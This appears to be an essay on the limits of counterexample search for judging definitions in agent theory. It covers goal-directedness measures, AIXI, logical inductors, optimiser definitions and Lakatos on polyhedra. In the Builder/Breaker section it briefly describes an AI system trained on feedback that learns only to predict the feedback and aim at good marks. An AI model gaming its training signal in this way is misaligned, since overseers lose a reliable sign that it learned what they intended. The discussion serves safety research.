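# Limits of counterexample search for judging definitions in agent theory

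## Definitions in agent theory and how they are tested

Agent theory, which many of its researchers call agent foundations, is the mathematical study of agents. An agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of goals. A person, a chess program and a mouse looking for food are all agents in this loose sense, and the field looks for what they have in common, regardless of what they are made of. Much of the work is proposing definitions. A researcher takes an informal notion, such as goal-directedness, intelligence, optimal action or good reasoning under uncertainty, and writes down a mathematical condition that should capture it. Other researchers then look for counterexamples, which are cases that meet the condition but don't fit the notion, or that fit the notion but don't meet the condition.

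The informal notion is the *target concept*, and the proposed condition is the *candidate definition*. A *counterexample* is a case that the definition includes and the target concept excludes, or the reverse. Recognising one requires a *verdict*, a judgment of whether the case falls under the target concept, made without consulting the candidate definition. A definition is *faithful* if it agrees with its target concept in the cases and uses that matter for its purpose, even if it disagrees elsewhere.

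### Why so much of the work is defining

Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, places the field somewhere between mathematics and science. Agent theorists want to understand something real, as scientists do, but they work almost entirely by proof and reflection, because being an agent does not depend on being made of neurons or silicon. They do not yet know which mathematical objects to study, so much of their work is finding out what the theorems should be about. Altair's model for the field is the theory of computation. Once Alan Turing and others had a definition of computing that fitted what they wanted to build, they could prove a great deal without checking it against machines.

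One commenter on Altair's essay replied that computation may be a lucky exception, since most intuitive notions do not formalise neatly, and that a theory of agents should be tested on humans and existing AI systems. Altair sees little use for such experiments. If Altair is right, researchers have to check definitions mostly with counterexamples, where other fields would use experiments.

AI safety gives a more practical reason for wanting definitions. *Why Agent Foundations?* (Wentworth, 2022) describes engineers who worry that a secure device leaks information by radio, so they design it to make the leaked signal have zero correlation with the signals inside. An adversary then recovers the secrets from subtler statistics. Zero correlation was only a stand-in for "no leak". For example, a signal that takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often has zero correlation with its own square, yet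 the square reveals whether the signal was 0. Had the engineers required zero mutual information, a quantity that vanishes only when two signals are statistically independent, the adversary could have recovered nothing from the leak. Wentworth calls a formulation that holds up under this kind of pressure a "True Name". The notions that still need one include optimisation, goals, world models, abstraction and counterfactuals.

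Demski (2022), in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, reaches much the same list in a different way. When one researcher proposes a plan for safe AI and another tries to break it, words like "agent", "optimization" and "values" keep coming up, and the argument can't progress until someone makes them precise. But Demski finds the demand for True Names too strict. For example, a quantilizer picks at random among the better actions available to it instead of taking the very best. Its safety guarantee fails under too much optimisation, but the theory specifies the limit, and the guarantee is useful within it. The same odd case could therefore rule out a definition that has to hold under any amount of pressure without ruling out one meant for a narrower purpose.

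### Three kinds of definition

How much a counterexample matters depends on how closely the definition has to match earlier use of the term. A *stipulative* definition assigns a meaning and does not have to match earlier use. It cannot be false, because it makes no claim that a fact could contradict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) gives the example of "raimex", an invented word for a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. Nobody will ever find an irrational raimex, because an irrational being would not be a raimex.

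A stipulative definition can still be faulty. Suppose someone stipulates that a number x is G when x is greater than y and less than 10, but leaves y open. Then 5 is G if y is 3 but not if y is 7, so the definition produces a contradiction. A sound stipulation must fix the use of the new term, and it must not let anyone prove new facts about other things, such as the moon. Logic alone is enough to find such faults, without any judgment about a target concept.

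A *descriptive* definition answers to existing use. When a philosopher defines "know" or "free", a clash with the way people use the word counts as an objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry separates three grades of success:

- An extensionally adequate definition has no actual counterexamples. Defining George Washington as the first President of the United States passes this test and no higher one, because somebody else could have held the office first.
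- An intensionally adequate definition has no possible counterexamples either. On the view of the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, "water is H₂O" passes, since nothing could be water without being H₂O.
- A sense-adequate definition also gives the term the right meaning. "Water is H₂O" fails here, as people understood the word "water" perfectly well before they knew any chemistry.

Agent theory works mostly at the second grade. The powerful agents that concern Altair do not exist yet, so researchers have few actual cases to collect and imagine possible ones instead. A search for counterexamples cannot reach the third grade, because if two expressions cover the same things in every possible case, no counterexample exists, even if they differ in meaning.

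*Explication* lies between stipulation and description. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term for replacing a vague concept with a precise one that keeps its main uses and may depart from the rest. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication*, Carnap required the new concept to be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and simple. He did not call an explication correct or incorrect, because a vague concept has no exact boundary for the new one to match. For example, the definition of "planet" that astronomers adopted in 2006 kept eight of the nine familiar planets, and its exclusion of Pluto did not prove it mistaken.

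The standard example comes from set theory. A set has no order, so {1, 2} and {2, 1} are the same set, but mathematicians often need ordered pairs, in which ⟨1, 2⟩ and ⟨2, 1⟩ differ. They define the pair ⟨x, y⟩ as the set {{x}, {x, y}}. Then ⟨1, 2⟩ is {{1}, {1, 2}} and ⟨2, 1⟩ is {{2}, {1, 2}}, and the two differ because only the first has {1} as a member. In general, two pairs defined in this way are equal exactly when their first components are equal and their second components are equal, which is the essential property of pairs. The definition also has the strange consequence that 1 is a member of a member of ⟨1, 2⟩, which is no part of the ordinary idea of a pair. This would be a fair objection to a description of that idea, but not to an explication, because the pairs still behave as mathematicians need them to.

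The philosopher Peter Strawson thought that explication, the replacement of an everyday concept with a more exact one, often amounts to changing the subject, because puzzles about the everyday concept remain. This matters little for the concept of a pair, since nobody misses the everyday version. But people do care about the everyday concept of pursuing a goal, and an exact substitute that departs from it in the dangerous cases would be of little use to them.

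Definitions in agent theory have different aims. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected experts' informal definitions of human intelligence, extracted the common features and turned them into an equation, which they believe "formally captures the concept of machine intelligence in the broadest reasonable sense". This is close to a descriptive claim, so many kinds of counterexample could count against it. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, offer a criterion that captures "a portion" of good reasoning about logical facts, so an example of good reasoning that falls outside it is a much weaker objection. For either definition, a critic has to produce a counterexample. The most common complaint Legg and Hutter met at conferences was that their definition was obviously false, but none of the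 people who made it could point to a concrete flaw.

### AIXI and logical inductors

AIXI is an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 as a model of optimal action in an unknown world. At each step the agent acts and receives an observation and a numerical reward. It treats every environment that a computer program could generate as a hypothesis, gives simpler ones more weight, and adjusts the weights as observations come in. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward over the whole weighted mixture. It needs no separate rule for exploring, because it counts later rewards and so tries something new whenever the information is likely to increase them enough. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI* that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent does better on average across all computable environments under these weights, though another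 agent may well do better in a particular one. The weights depend on the choice of a universal Turing machine, a computer able to run any program, because simplicity here means having a short program on that machine. AIXI cannot be run because it is uncomputable, and the known algorithms that approach it with more and more computing time are impractical.

A logical inductor is an ideal reasoner about statements that logic settles but that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about such statements. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so the laws of probability require a reasoner to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. Garrabrant and colleagues instead treat a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays a dollar if the statement is true, so a belief of 50% is a price of 50 cents.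 Traders buy and sell at these prices while a theorem prover gradually settles one statement after another. The sequence of prices is a logical inductor if, roughly, no trader whose strategy can be computed efficiently ever makes unlimited profits at limited risk. If the prices kept missing a pattern that an efficient program could spot, a trader could keep profiting by betting on it, so the prices of a logical inductor must come to reflect the pattern. Logical inductors are computable, unlike AIXI. The definition also passes a test that Wentworth recommends for any definition, which is to prove that whatever satisfies it has the other properties one expects of the concept. Garrabrant and colleagues gathered twelve features of good reasoning from earlier writers, designed their criterion to secure two of them, and proved that the other ten follow.

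### How a search for counterexamples runs

Socrates tested definitions of justice by looking for counterexamples, and Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, set out this procedure explicitly so that language models could run it. The input is the name of a concept and a candidate definition. One player describes a concrete case that the definition would misclassify. A second player repairs the definition, and the loop starts again. The repair may not switch to a different concept, make the definition trivial or just list exceptions. A judge decides whether each proposed case shows that the definition is too broad, shows that it is too narrow, is already handled correctly, or is too confused or unrealistic to assess. For example, one counterexample the loop produced to "a game is an activity done for fun" was a stressed professional poker player who is not enjoying the evening.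 Poker is still a game, so the definition is too narrow.

In agent theory the candidate definition is usually a formula, and the search for counterexamples varies the parts of a small model. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of how far a system is pursuing a given goal. In its example, a mouse in the middle of a grid sees a piece of cheese to its left or its right with equal probability, then moves left or right. The measure is how much better an observer can predict the mouse's moves by supposing that it is trying for the cheese, at some level of competence, than by treating the moves as coin tosses. The observer's score is the average logarithm of the probability that the prediction gave to the actual move. Coin tossing scores −0.69. For a mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction scores −0.50, so its goal-directedness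 is the difference, 0.19. As one would hope, a mouse that always heads for the cheese gets the maximum, 0.69, because its moves are perfectly predictable, and a mouse that moves at random gets zero.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, as much as one that always eats it, because an observer who supposes that it reliably fails to get cheese predicts every move. MacDermott and colleagues discuss this result. They find it consistent with one intuition, that the measure tracks how unlikely the mouse's results are to be an accident, but they grant that one might prefer to call such a mouse negatively goal-directed. They suggest adding a minus sign to the score for any behaviour that does worse than chance, but leave it out for simplicity.

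Someone searching for counterexamples can also alter an existing example. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) remove the cheese from the mouse's grid. Every path is then equally good, so even wandering counts as optimal, and they conclude that the definition is too permissive. MacDermott and colleagues had proved that the score is zero whenever the agent cannot affect the outcome, so the formula seems to handle this case already. Rajcic and Søgaard answer that zero is then also the highest possible score, which makes all behaviours equally goal-directed. The example may be stronger evidence that the definition is too narrow, since a mouse that searches the grid for missing cheese is pursuing a goal in the ordinary sense but scores zero. In a further variant, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. If the model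 assigns value only to ending up in the hole, the score is again zero, but the modeller must decide whether that is the right way to model the scene before the formula can return any number.

The fleeing mouse's score takes one line of arithmetic to work out, but people who agree on the arithmetic can disagree about whether the score is wrong. Some may dismiss the case as a monster, the name the philosopher of mathematics Imre Lakatos used for examples that meet the letter of a definition but strike its defenders as too pathological to count. This raises the question of who or what is entitled to decide. A second question is how much a search can find out, since it inspects finitely many cases, each for finitely many steps. That is enough for the mouse, which makes one move with two possible results, so anybody can check every combination by hand. But nobody can compute what AIXI would do,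 and whether a market is a logical inductor depends on how it behaves over unlimited time.

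## What a counterexample to a definition refutes

A counterexample to a definition D of a concept C is a case x that meets the condition in D but does not fall under C, or the reverse. A critic who offers one must therefore establish two things. The first is whether x meets the condition, which is a *formal finding* when D is a formula, because the critic can calculate or prove it. The second is whether x falls under C, which is a judgment called the *verdict*. For the mouse that always runs away from the cheese, the formal finding is a score of 0.69, the highest possible. The mouse is a counterexample if the verdict is that an animal running away from cheese is not pursuing it.

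No calculation can supply the verdict on whether a system is pursuing a goal. A procedure that decided this in every possible case would already be an exact definition of goal-directedness, and nobody would need D. Agent theorists propose definitions because they have no such procedure. If they had one, they might still want D, perhaps because D is easier to prove things about, but whether the two agree would then be an ordinary mathematical question.

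A counterexample refutes the claim that D captures C. It does not refute D itself, which is a condition and therefore neither true nor false. Theorems about D also remain true. For example, MacDermott and colleagues proved that doubling the value of the cheese does not change a mouse's score. If the critic is right about the fleeing mouse, that theorem still holds, but it is about something other than goal-directedness.

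Counterexamples to mathematical conjectures work differently. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39, so someone might conjecture that it always does. But at n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Arithmetic alone refutes the conjecture, without anyone having to ask what "prime" ought to mean, so anyone who still defends it is making a mistake. Someone who insists that the fleeing mouse is strongly goal-directed may be using the term oddly, but has made no mistake in the calculation.

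### Faults that need no verdict on a case

Logic alone can expose some faulty definitions, such as the earlier one with a loose variable, under which 5 both is and is not G. Circular definitions are harder to judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this example: x is G if x is Socrates, or if x is Plato and x is G, or if x is Aristotle and x is not G. Under this definition, Socrates is G. Plato can be supposed either G or not G without contradiction, but either supposition about Aristotle leads to a contradiction.

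A circular form is not always a fault, though. Mathematicians define powers by setting m⁰ = 1 and mⁿ⁺¹ = mⁿ × m. This uses powers to define powers, but every calculation reaches m⁰ in finitely many steps. Some logicians accept even the definition of G, because the ordinary word "true" behaves the same way. The sentence "What I am now saying is not true" is true if it isn't true, yet people keep using the word.

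A definition can also imply too much. Hume's Principle states that the number of Fs equals the number of Gs exactly when the Fs and Gs can be paired one to one. Adding this seemingly harmless account of the phrase "the number of" to second-order logic, a standard system for reasoning about properties as well as objects, lets a logician prove that at least n objects exist, for any n. A convention about a phrase should not settle how many things there are. The logician George Boolos later found a principle of the same form that is consistent by itself but contradicts Hume's Principle.

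A definition may also settle too little. In 1900 Alessandro Padoa described a way to show this, which is a kind of counterexample search. The searcher looks for two interpretations that satisfy the definition and agree on all the old vocabulary but differ on the new term. If such a pair exists, the definition does not fix the term's use. The searcher does not have to judge which interpretation is right.

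MacDermott and colleagues raise a similar objection to an algorithm that two of them had helped write, which searches causal diagrams for agents. The algorithm relies on the modeller to mark some variables as "mechanisms", meaning that they describe how other variables get their values. A modeller can draw the example of the mouse and the cheese with or without mechanism variables, but the algorithm finds an agent only in the drawing that includes them. Anyone who accepts that both drawings depict the same situation has to reject one of the answers, even without deciding whether a mouse is an agent.

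Finally, a condition may be useless because nothing meets it or because everything does. If a goal may refer to a system's own actions, every system that behaves predictably is perfectly pursuing the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues point out this problem with their own measure and avoid it by measuring goals in terms of other variables, such as where the mouse ends up. Pareto optimality, one of the standards proposed for AIXI, has a similar defect because every policy meets it. To call this a defect, a critic has to assume that the target concept applies to some things and not to others, but doesn't have to decide whether it applies to any particular thing.

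### When formal requirements stand in for the concept

Researchers can also rely less on verdicts by stating general requirements that any good definition of C should satisfy. MacDermott and colleagues describe a goal by a utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome. The zero and unit of this scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so replacing U with aU + b should not change the score. They prove that the score stays the same for every b and every nonzero a. They also require the score to be lowest for completely random behaviour and highest for behaviour that is the only best way to achieve the goal.

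These requirements imply the odd result about the fleeing mouse. Let U be +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. Multiplying U by a = −1 makes missing the cheese worth +1. Since the score may not change, every mouse must be as goal-directed towards missing the cheese as towards getting it. The fleeing mouse has found the only best way to miss the cheese, so it must have the highest score for missing it, and therefore also for getting it. This argument doesn't use the formula, so any measure that satisfies both requirements gives the fleeing mouse the highest score. No measure can also satisfy a requirement that a fleeing mouse score lower than a mouse that eats the cheese.

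The proof shows that one requirement must be dropped, but not which one. With the minus sign that MacDermott and colleagues suggest for behaviour that does worse than chance, the fleeing mouse would score −0.69. The score would then stay the same only for positive a, and random behaviour, at zero, would no longer have the lowest score. There is a good reason to accept the restriction to positive a. Changing the unit of a utility scale leaves an agent's preferences unchanged, whereas multiplying by −1 reverses them all, so the arbitrariness of the scale never justified negative values of a. But someone who wants to know only how unlikely the mouse's results are to be an accident has no reason to give up the original requirements. Choosing which requirement to drop means deciding what the measure is for, so it still depends on a judgment about the target concept, though one about principles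 instead of cases.

The debate over Hume's Principle shows that people can keep disagreeing long after the proofs are settled. Everyone accepts that the principle violates the ban on definitions that let one prove new facts about what exists. It also violates *eliminability*, the rule that any sentence containing the new term must be translatable into one without it. The philosopher Crispin Wright responded by relaxing the ban on new facts and dropping eliminability. Øystein Linnebo instead accepts only principles that satisfy both rules in suitable contexts. Stephen Mackereth and Jeremy Avigad keep the ban in full and drop eliminability. None of them has made a logical error that the others could point out.

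### What the search is good at

The best argument for searching for counterexamples is that computer scientists have turned it into a reliable method for problems of a very similar shape. They often need to find an object that works in every one of an enormous number of situations, such as a program that gives the right output for every input. In symbols, they want an e such that F(e, u) holds for all u. *Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications* (2016) describes the standard loop, which goes by the name of counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. It keeps a list of situations, empty at first, and runs as follows:

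1. Find a candidate e that works in every situation on the list. If there is none, stop, because the problem has no solution.
2. Look for a situation u in which e fails. If there is none, stop, because e is a solution.
3. Add u to the list and go back to step 1.

*Automated and Sound Synthesis of Lyapunov Functions with SMT Solvers* (2020) gives a small example in which the task is to find a function g such that g(x) + 1 is greater than zero for every real number x. A learner proposes candidates and a verifier checks them. The learner first proposes g(x) = x, and the verifier finds that this fails at x = −1, where the sum is zero. The next candidate must work at least at −1, and the learner proposes g(x) = x². The verifier finds no counterexample, since x² + 1 is never less than 1, and the loop ends after one correction.

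The loop is efficient because the learner only has to consider the few situations on the list, rather than all situations at once. According to *Are There Good Mistakes?* (2014), the loop is certain to finish with the correct program if there are finitely many candidates, but may run forever if there are infinitely many. The paper also found that loops that use any counterexample can solve the same problems as loops that always use the smallest one.

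The search for a definition has the same form, since the researcher wants a D that agrees with C about every case x. Researchers carry out step 1 when they repair a definition to fit all the verdicts so far. Step 2 is different. In *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015), the verifier receives a specification along with the candidate program and looks for an input on which the program violates the specification. Agent theorists have no specification of C to give a verifier, so a person has to judge the cases instead.

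The loop never removes a verdict from its list, so a single wrong verdict permanently excludes the correct definition. Contradictory verdicts are worse because no candidate can satisfy both, so the loop stops at step 1 with the result that no definition exists, even though the error is in the list. People who use the method on definitions therefore need a way to remove verdicts, which the loop does not provide.

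In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Demski describes a looser version for people. A Builder makes proposals and a Breaker attacks them, but the two cooperate, each responsible for avoiding a different kind of error. The Breaker can show that one of the Builder's assumptions is doubtful, or can find a case that fits all the assumptions and still turns out badly. Demski thinks the Breaker should look for counterexamples that eliminate as many similar proposals as possible. For example, when people train an AI system with feedback, whatever they reward fits both a system that has learned the intended lesson and one that has learned to predict the feedback and aims only at good marks. The second system is a counterexample to any definition of "has learned what we meant" as "gets good feedback", whatever its details. If the Breaker can find only small technical faults, Demski takes this as a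 good sign, because a more basic objection would have come up first.

*My research methodology* applies a similar method to algorithms for training safe AI, alternating between proposing an algorithm and telling a story about how it could go badly wrong. This is fast because it is often easier to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to predict how it will behave in practice. One of the essay's counterexamples was impossible as first written. In the story, an AI system simulated the world at the level of atoms, but the author then noticed that no computer could run such a simulation of a scene that included the computer itself. A more complicated version of the story avoided the contradiction, so the objection still held. The author concedes that nobody has said precisely what makes a story "plausible" enough to count.

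One commenter on Demski's essay complained that the method leads people to treat every speculative danger as a fact and design around it, until they are exploring only a tiny, contorted part of the possibilities. The commenter thought researchers should sometimes test by experiment whether the danger is real. Demski replied that the Builder can always argue back, but conceded that people may tend to treat counterexamples as decisive and forget to revisit proposals they rejected. The complaint also applies to definitions, since a researcher who adds a clause for every odd case may end up with a definition that fits all the verdicts but is useless for anything else.

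### The dispute over measuring goal-directedness

The measure that MacDermott and colleagues proposed is precise enough to show which disagreements are about the calculation and which are about the verdict. In their terms a *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For every level of success that some policy could reach, they take the most random policy that reaches it. An observer who knew only the agent's goal and its level of competence would have no reason to predict anything more definite than this. The goal-directedness of a policy π towards U is then

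max over p of E[ Σ ( log p(action) − log(1/k) ) ],

where p ranges over these most random policies, k is the number of available actions, the sum runs over the agent's decisions, and E is the average over what happens when the agent follows π.

When there is only one decision, each p gives an action a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β stands for competence. For the mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best β is log 2. Going to the cheese then has weight 2 and going away has weight ½, so the predicted probability of going to the cheese is 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8, which matches the mouse's behavior. For the fleeing mouse, the best β is minus infinity.

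The formula applies to a model of a mouse, so someone has to decide what the mouse's options are and which outcomes have value before calculating a score. Much of Rajcic and Søgaard's criticism of the measure concerns this step. One of their examples, which they don't offer as an objection, is still a useful check. It replaces the mouse with a stone. A stone has only one option, so k is 1, every prediction is certain to be right, and the score is zero. Nobody thinks a stone wants cheese, so the formal result agrees with the intuitive verdict.

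The stone example also helps answer Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about the missing cheese, which relied on zero being the highest score available in that case. Zero is also the highest score a stone can get, but that does not make the stone fully goal-directed. The formal finding therefore does not support their claim that the definition is too permissive.

In the black hole example, however, the mouse's move does change its route into the hole. A modeller might well draw a chain of arrows from the move to the utility, and then MacDermott and colleagues' theorem about agents that cannot affect the outcome does not apply. The score stays at zero as long as both routes are worth the same. But if the modeller gives value to entering the hole from the left, a mouse that always turns left scores 0.69. Both scores are correct for their models, so Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the answer in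 this example depends on how the modeller describes the world.

Rajcic and Søgaard's hardest case has two mice on the same grid. Each smells the cheese, sees the other's decision and chooses where to go, both at the same time. Each decision depends on the other, so the causal diagram contains a loop, and the measure is defined only for diagrams without loops. Rajcic and Søgaard say this makes the problem computationally intractable. They discuss methods from game theory for dealing with it, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

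A score that takes too long to calculate is no evidence that the definition is unfaithful, because a case can meet a condition even if checking is impractical. A better objection is that the measure assigns no score at all to two mice racing for cheese, since most people would say that both are pursuing it. The modeller can remove the loop between the two mice by treating the second mouse's behaviour as a fixed feature of the surroundings, but then has to ignore the possibility that it is reacting to the first. The example shows that the definition leaves out some agents, which is different from misclassifying them.

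A critic could use a result from MacDermott and colleagues' own experiments. They put an agent in a small grid with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards it. The agent always followed the best policy for reaching the goal, and they made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four. The agent's goal-directedness, measured against the reward it was actually pursuing, fell from 37.8 to 18.9. In ordinary speech, an agent that does everything it can to reach a goal does not become half as goal-directed when the goal gets bigger.

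They explain that more policies do well when a task is easy, so success is weaker evidence that the agent is trying. Elsewhere they recommend reading the score as the *evidence* that a set of variables provides about goal-directedness, and they warn that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness. This reading answers the critic and handles the mouse with no cheese, whose wandering is no evidence either way, but it changes the target concept. A score can accurately measure the evidence for a goal and still be a poor measure of how strongly a system pursues it, just as a thermometer reading is good evidence of an infection without measuring its severity.

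The same experiment shows that the formal finding can be uncertain too. When the goal is unknown, the definition takes the highest score over a class of possible goals. If the class includes the actual reward, this score can't be lower than the score for that reward. But with the single-square goal, the experiment gave an average of 34.3 for the unknown goal and 37.8 for the actual one. The algorithm searches for the best goal by gradual improvement and may miss it, so its result is only a lower bound on the highest score.

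Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how anyone could tell whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese, or wants only to stop being hungry. MacDermott and colleagues had proved that if a mouse's moves affect whether it eats only by changing where it is, then the mouse must be at least as goal-directed towards being in certain places as towards eating. They welcome this result because it means that an observer can find signs of a distant goal in what an agent does today. Someone who shares Rajcic and Søgaard's worry can accept the proof and still see the result as a defect in the measure, which cannot tell a final goal from a step on the way to it.

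Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from these difficulties that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score describes only how well a model fits a system. This conclusion is in tension with their examples, because if there is no fact about whether the wandering mouse is pursuing cheese, a definition cannot get it wrong. They can still object that the results are unintuitive, but only to people who share the intuition. MacDermott and colleagues start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that one may attribute goals to a system to the extent that this helps to predict what it does. Someone who holds that view has little reason to find the fleeing mouse strange.

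### Bottle caps, livers and a Go player

Definitions of an optimiser have had similar problems. On one common type of definition, a system optimises some quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system did not exist or did something random. One of two counterexamples in Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* is a bottle cap, an example Filan credits to Demski. Without the cap, the water in the bottle would evaporate or spill, so the cap counts as optimising the amount of water in the bottle. Filan considers the cap only a rigid object that somebody designed to keep the water in, rather than an optimiser.

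The cap is not a counterexample to every definition of this type. Eliezer Yudkowsky's version counts something as an optimiser only if describing it that way is simpler than describing it physically, and the cap's physical description, "a rigid object of a certain shape", is very simple. Filan therefore uses the liver, which is more complicated. Without a liver, its owner would be dead and earning nothing, and it is hard to think of anything else the liver could do that would raise the owner's bank balance much further. The definition therefore implies that the liver is optimising the bank balance, which seems wrong.

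None of the people who replied disputed the formal finding, and several accepted the verdict and proposed repairs. One pointed out that evolution had produced the liver and human designers had produced the cap, and suggested calling such things "downstream from an optimiser". Filan answered that the earth's crust would then be downstream from an optimiser of the number of Holiday Inns. Another suggested that an optimiser must be able to sense the state of something and have at least two ways of affecting it. This excludes the cap and nearly excludes the liver, because the liver senses the blood but not the bank account. It may include the bubbles in boiling water, which move towards lower pressure, but the commenter was content to leave that case vague.

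A third commenter rejected the concept altogether, arguing that optimisers exist only in the minds of people who don't understand how a thing works, just as bubbles look alive until one knows the physics. Filan replied that some decision-making algorithms still look like optimisation even to someone who understands them completely, down to the physical level.

Filan's later *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* gives a counterexample in the opposite direction, modelled on a thought experiment about moral responsibility. Alice decides to shoot Bob and does so, unaware that a chip in her brain would have forced her to shoot if she had decided against it. She seems responsible, although she could not have done otherwise. In Filan's version, a good Go player is thinking hard about how to win. The player doesn't know that the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind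 them, ready to take over if they vanish or start making terrible moves. Removing the player would make victory more likely, so under the definition the player is not optimising for victory.

One reader doubted the verdict, arguing that if the player wanted that side to win by any means, then not letting Shin play was a failure to pursue the goal well, and if the player wanted to win without help, the goal was a different one. But the reader saw a problem with this answer, because the player does not know Shin is there. Judging the player fairly requires knowing what the player believes, and nobody has a general method for inferring a system's beliefs from its physical workings.

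### Can a definition of an agent simply be wrong?

Someone might object that all of this treats "agent" and "optimiser" as matters of usage, when they may be natural kinds like gold, and a definition of gold can be wrong. The philosopher John Locke distinguished the idea people attach to the word "gold", of something yellow, heavy and malleable, from the hidden constitution on which those properties depend. We find a *nominal* definition, which explains the word, by studying how people use it, and a *real* definition, which describes what the thing is, by studying the thing. A chemist who defined gold as the element with 80 protons would be wrong, because gold has 79, and could not defend the definition by saying that definitions cannot be false.

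Filan takes this view of agents, having described agency as "a mechanical fact about the workings of a system" when looking back on the bottle-cap essay. Filan's practical aim is to tell, by inspecting a program, whether it is an optimiser before running it, since running it might be dangerous. A definition based on behaviour would help little with that, even if it classified the liver correctly.

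But the chemist's definition fails in the same way as any other failed definition. The condition "has 80 protons" is a legitimate one, which mercury meets, but the claim that it picks out gold is false. Refuting that claim requires pieces of gold, such as coins and rings, that people can identify without counting protons. Natural kinds differ from other cases in that people can correct their verdicts about them. Once chemists know what the standard samples have in common, they can test a doubtful nugget, and the result takes precedence over the prospector's opinion. People who took iron pyrite for gold because it looks like gold were mistaken. If agents are a natural kind, some of the verdicts about mice and livers may be mistaken in the same way, and a definition that conflicts with them may be right.

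This can happen only if clear examples of agents share some structure that each doubtful case either has or lacks. In the same review, Filan reported knowing of no definition yet, in terms of a system's workings, that avoids the counterexamples. Rajcic and Søgaard offer some evidence that no such structure exists. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. With enough networks for reliable statistics, the classifier did no better than chance. They infer that systems with the same goal can have quite different internal structures.

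The experiment's result is weak evidence against a natural kind. The experiment tested whether one can tell two goals apart, not whether one can tell a system with a goal from one without. The classifier also saw only raw weights, and a common structure might show up only in a more abstract description, just as two programs can carry out the same algorithm without sharing any code. But chemists had a test for gold before they used it to correct people's judgments about what was gold, and agent theorists do not yet have such a test for agents.

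## Deciding whether a counterexample is a monster

Chemists can overrule a prospector because they have a test for gold. Without such a test, people must argue over whether an awkward case defeats a definition or is a monster they may ignore. Mathematicians spent much of the nineteenth century arguing this way about what counts as a polyhedron, a solid with flat faces and straight edges. *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (Lakatos, 1963) retells the argument as a classroom dialogue in which the pupils take positions that real mathematicians took, with the history in footnotes.

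### Euler's formula and the hollow cube

In 1750 Leonhard Euler noticed that the number of corners of a polyhedron, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, always seemed to be 2. In symbols, V − E + F = 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, and a pyramid with four triangular faces gives 4 − 6 + 4 = 2. Augustin-Louis Cauchy published a proof in 1811. Lakatos's version of it has three steps:

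1. Imagine that the polyhedron is hollow and made of thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. One face is now missing, so it is enough to show that V − E + F = 1 for the flat network.
2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same.
3. Remove the triangles one by one in a suitable order. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one corner and one face, so the total again stays the same. The last triangle has 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

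Soon afterwards Simon Lhuilier, who had seen crystals enclosed in other crystals in a friend's mineral collection, described a cube with a cubical hollow inside it. The two nested cubes have 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, so corners minus edges plus faces is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. He also described a solid shaped like a picture frame, which gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0 if the joints at its corners count as edges.

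People disagreed about whether the two objects were polyhedra and, if they were, what to do about the formula. Nobody disputed these sums, which anyone could check.

### Five ways to respond

The simplest response is *surrender*. One pupil says that a single counterexample refutes the conjecture as well as ten would, so the class should scrap both the conjecture and its proof. This reasoning is sound if the hollow cube is a polyhedron. But the formula holds for many solids, and someone who merely gives it up won't find out why.

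*Monster-barring* saves the formula by changing the definition. A polyhedron was usually defined as a solid bounded by polygons, which the hollow cube satisfies. Defenders of the formula replied that a polyhedron is a surface made of polygons, so the hollow cube is two polyhedra, one inside the other. Critics then joined two pyramids along an edge, which makes one connected surface with V − E + F = 3, and the defenders added that exactly two faces must meet at every edge. To exclude the picture frame, Ernest de Jonquières required that every point in space lie on a plane that cuts the polyhedron in a single polygon. No plane through the opening of the frame does so. Lakatos remarks that this rule also excludes some dented solids that have no hole. One exasperated pupil suggests defining a polyhedron as anything for which V − E + F = 2, which would make the formula true by definition and therefore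 uninformative.

Someone who practises *exception-barring* admits that the hollow cube is a polyhedron and restricts the theorem to polyhedra without cavities or tunnels. The joined pyramids force another exception, for "multiple structure". Then somebody puts a small cube on top of a larger one, which has none of these features but gives 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. Since a list of exceptions can always miss one, the pupil who drew it up restricts the theorem further, to convex polyhedra, which have no dents. This is much safer, but it excludes many dented solids that obey the formula.

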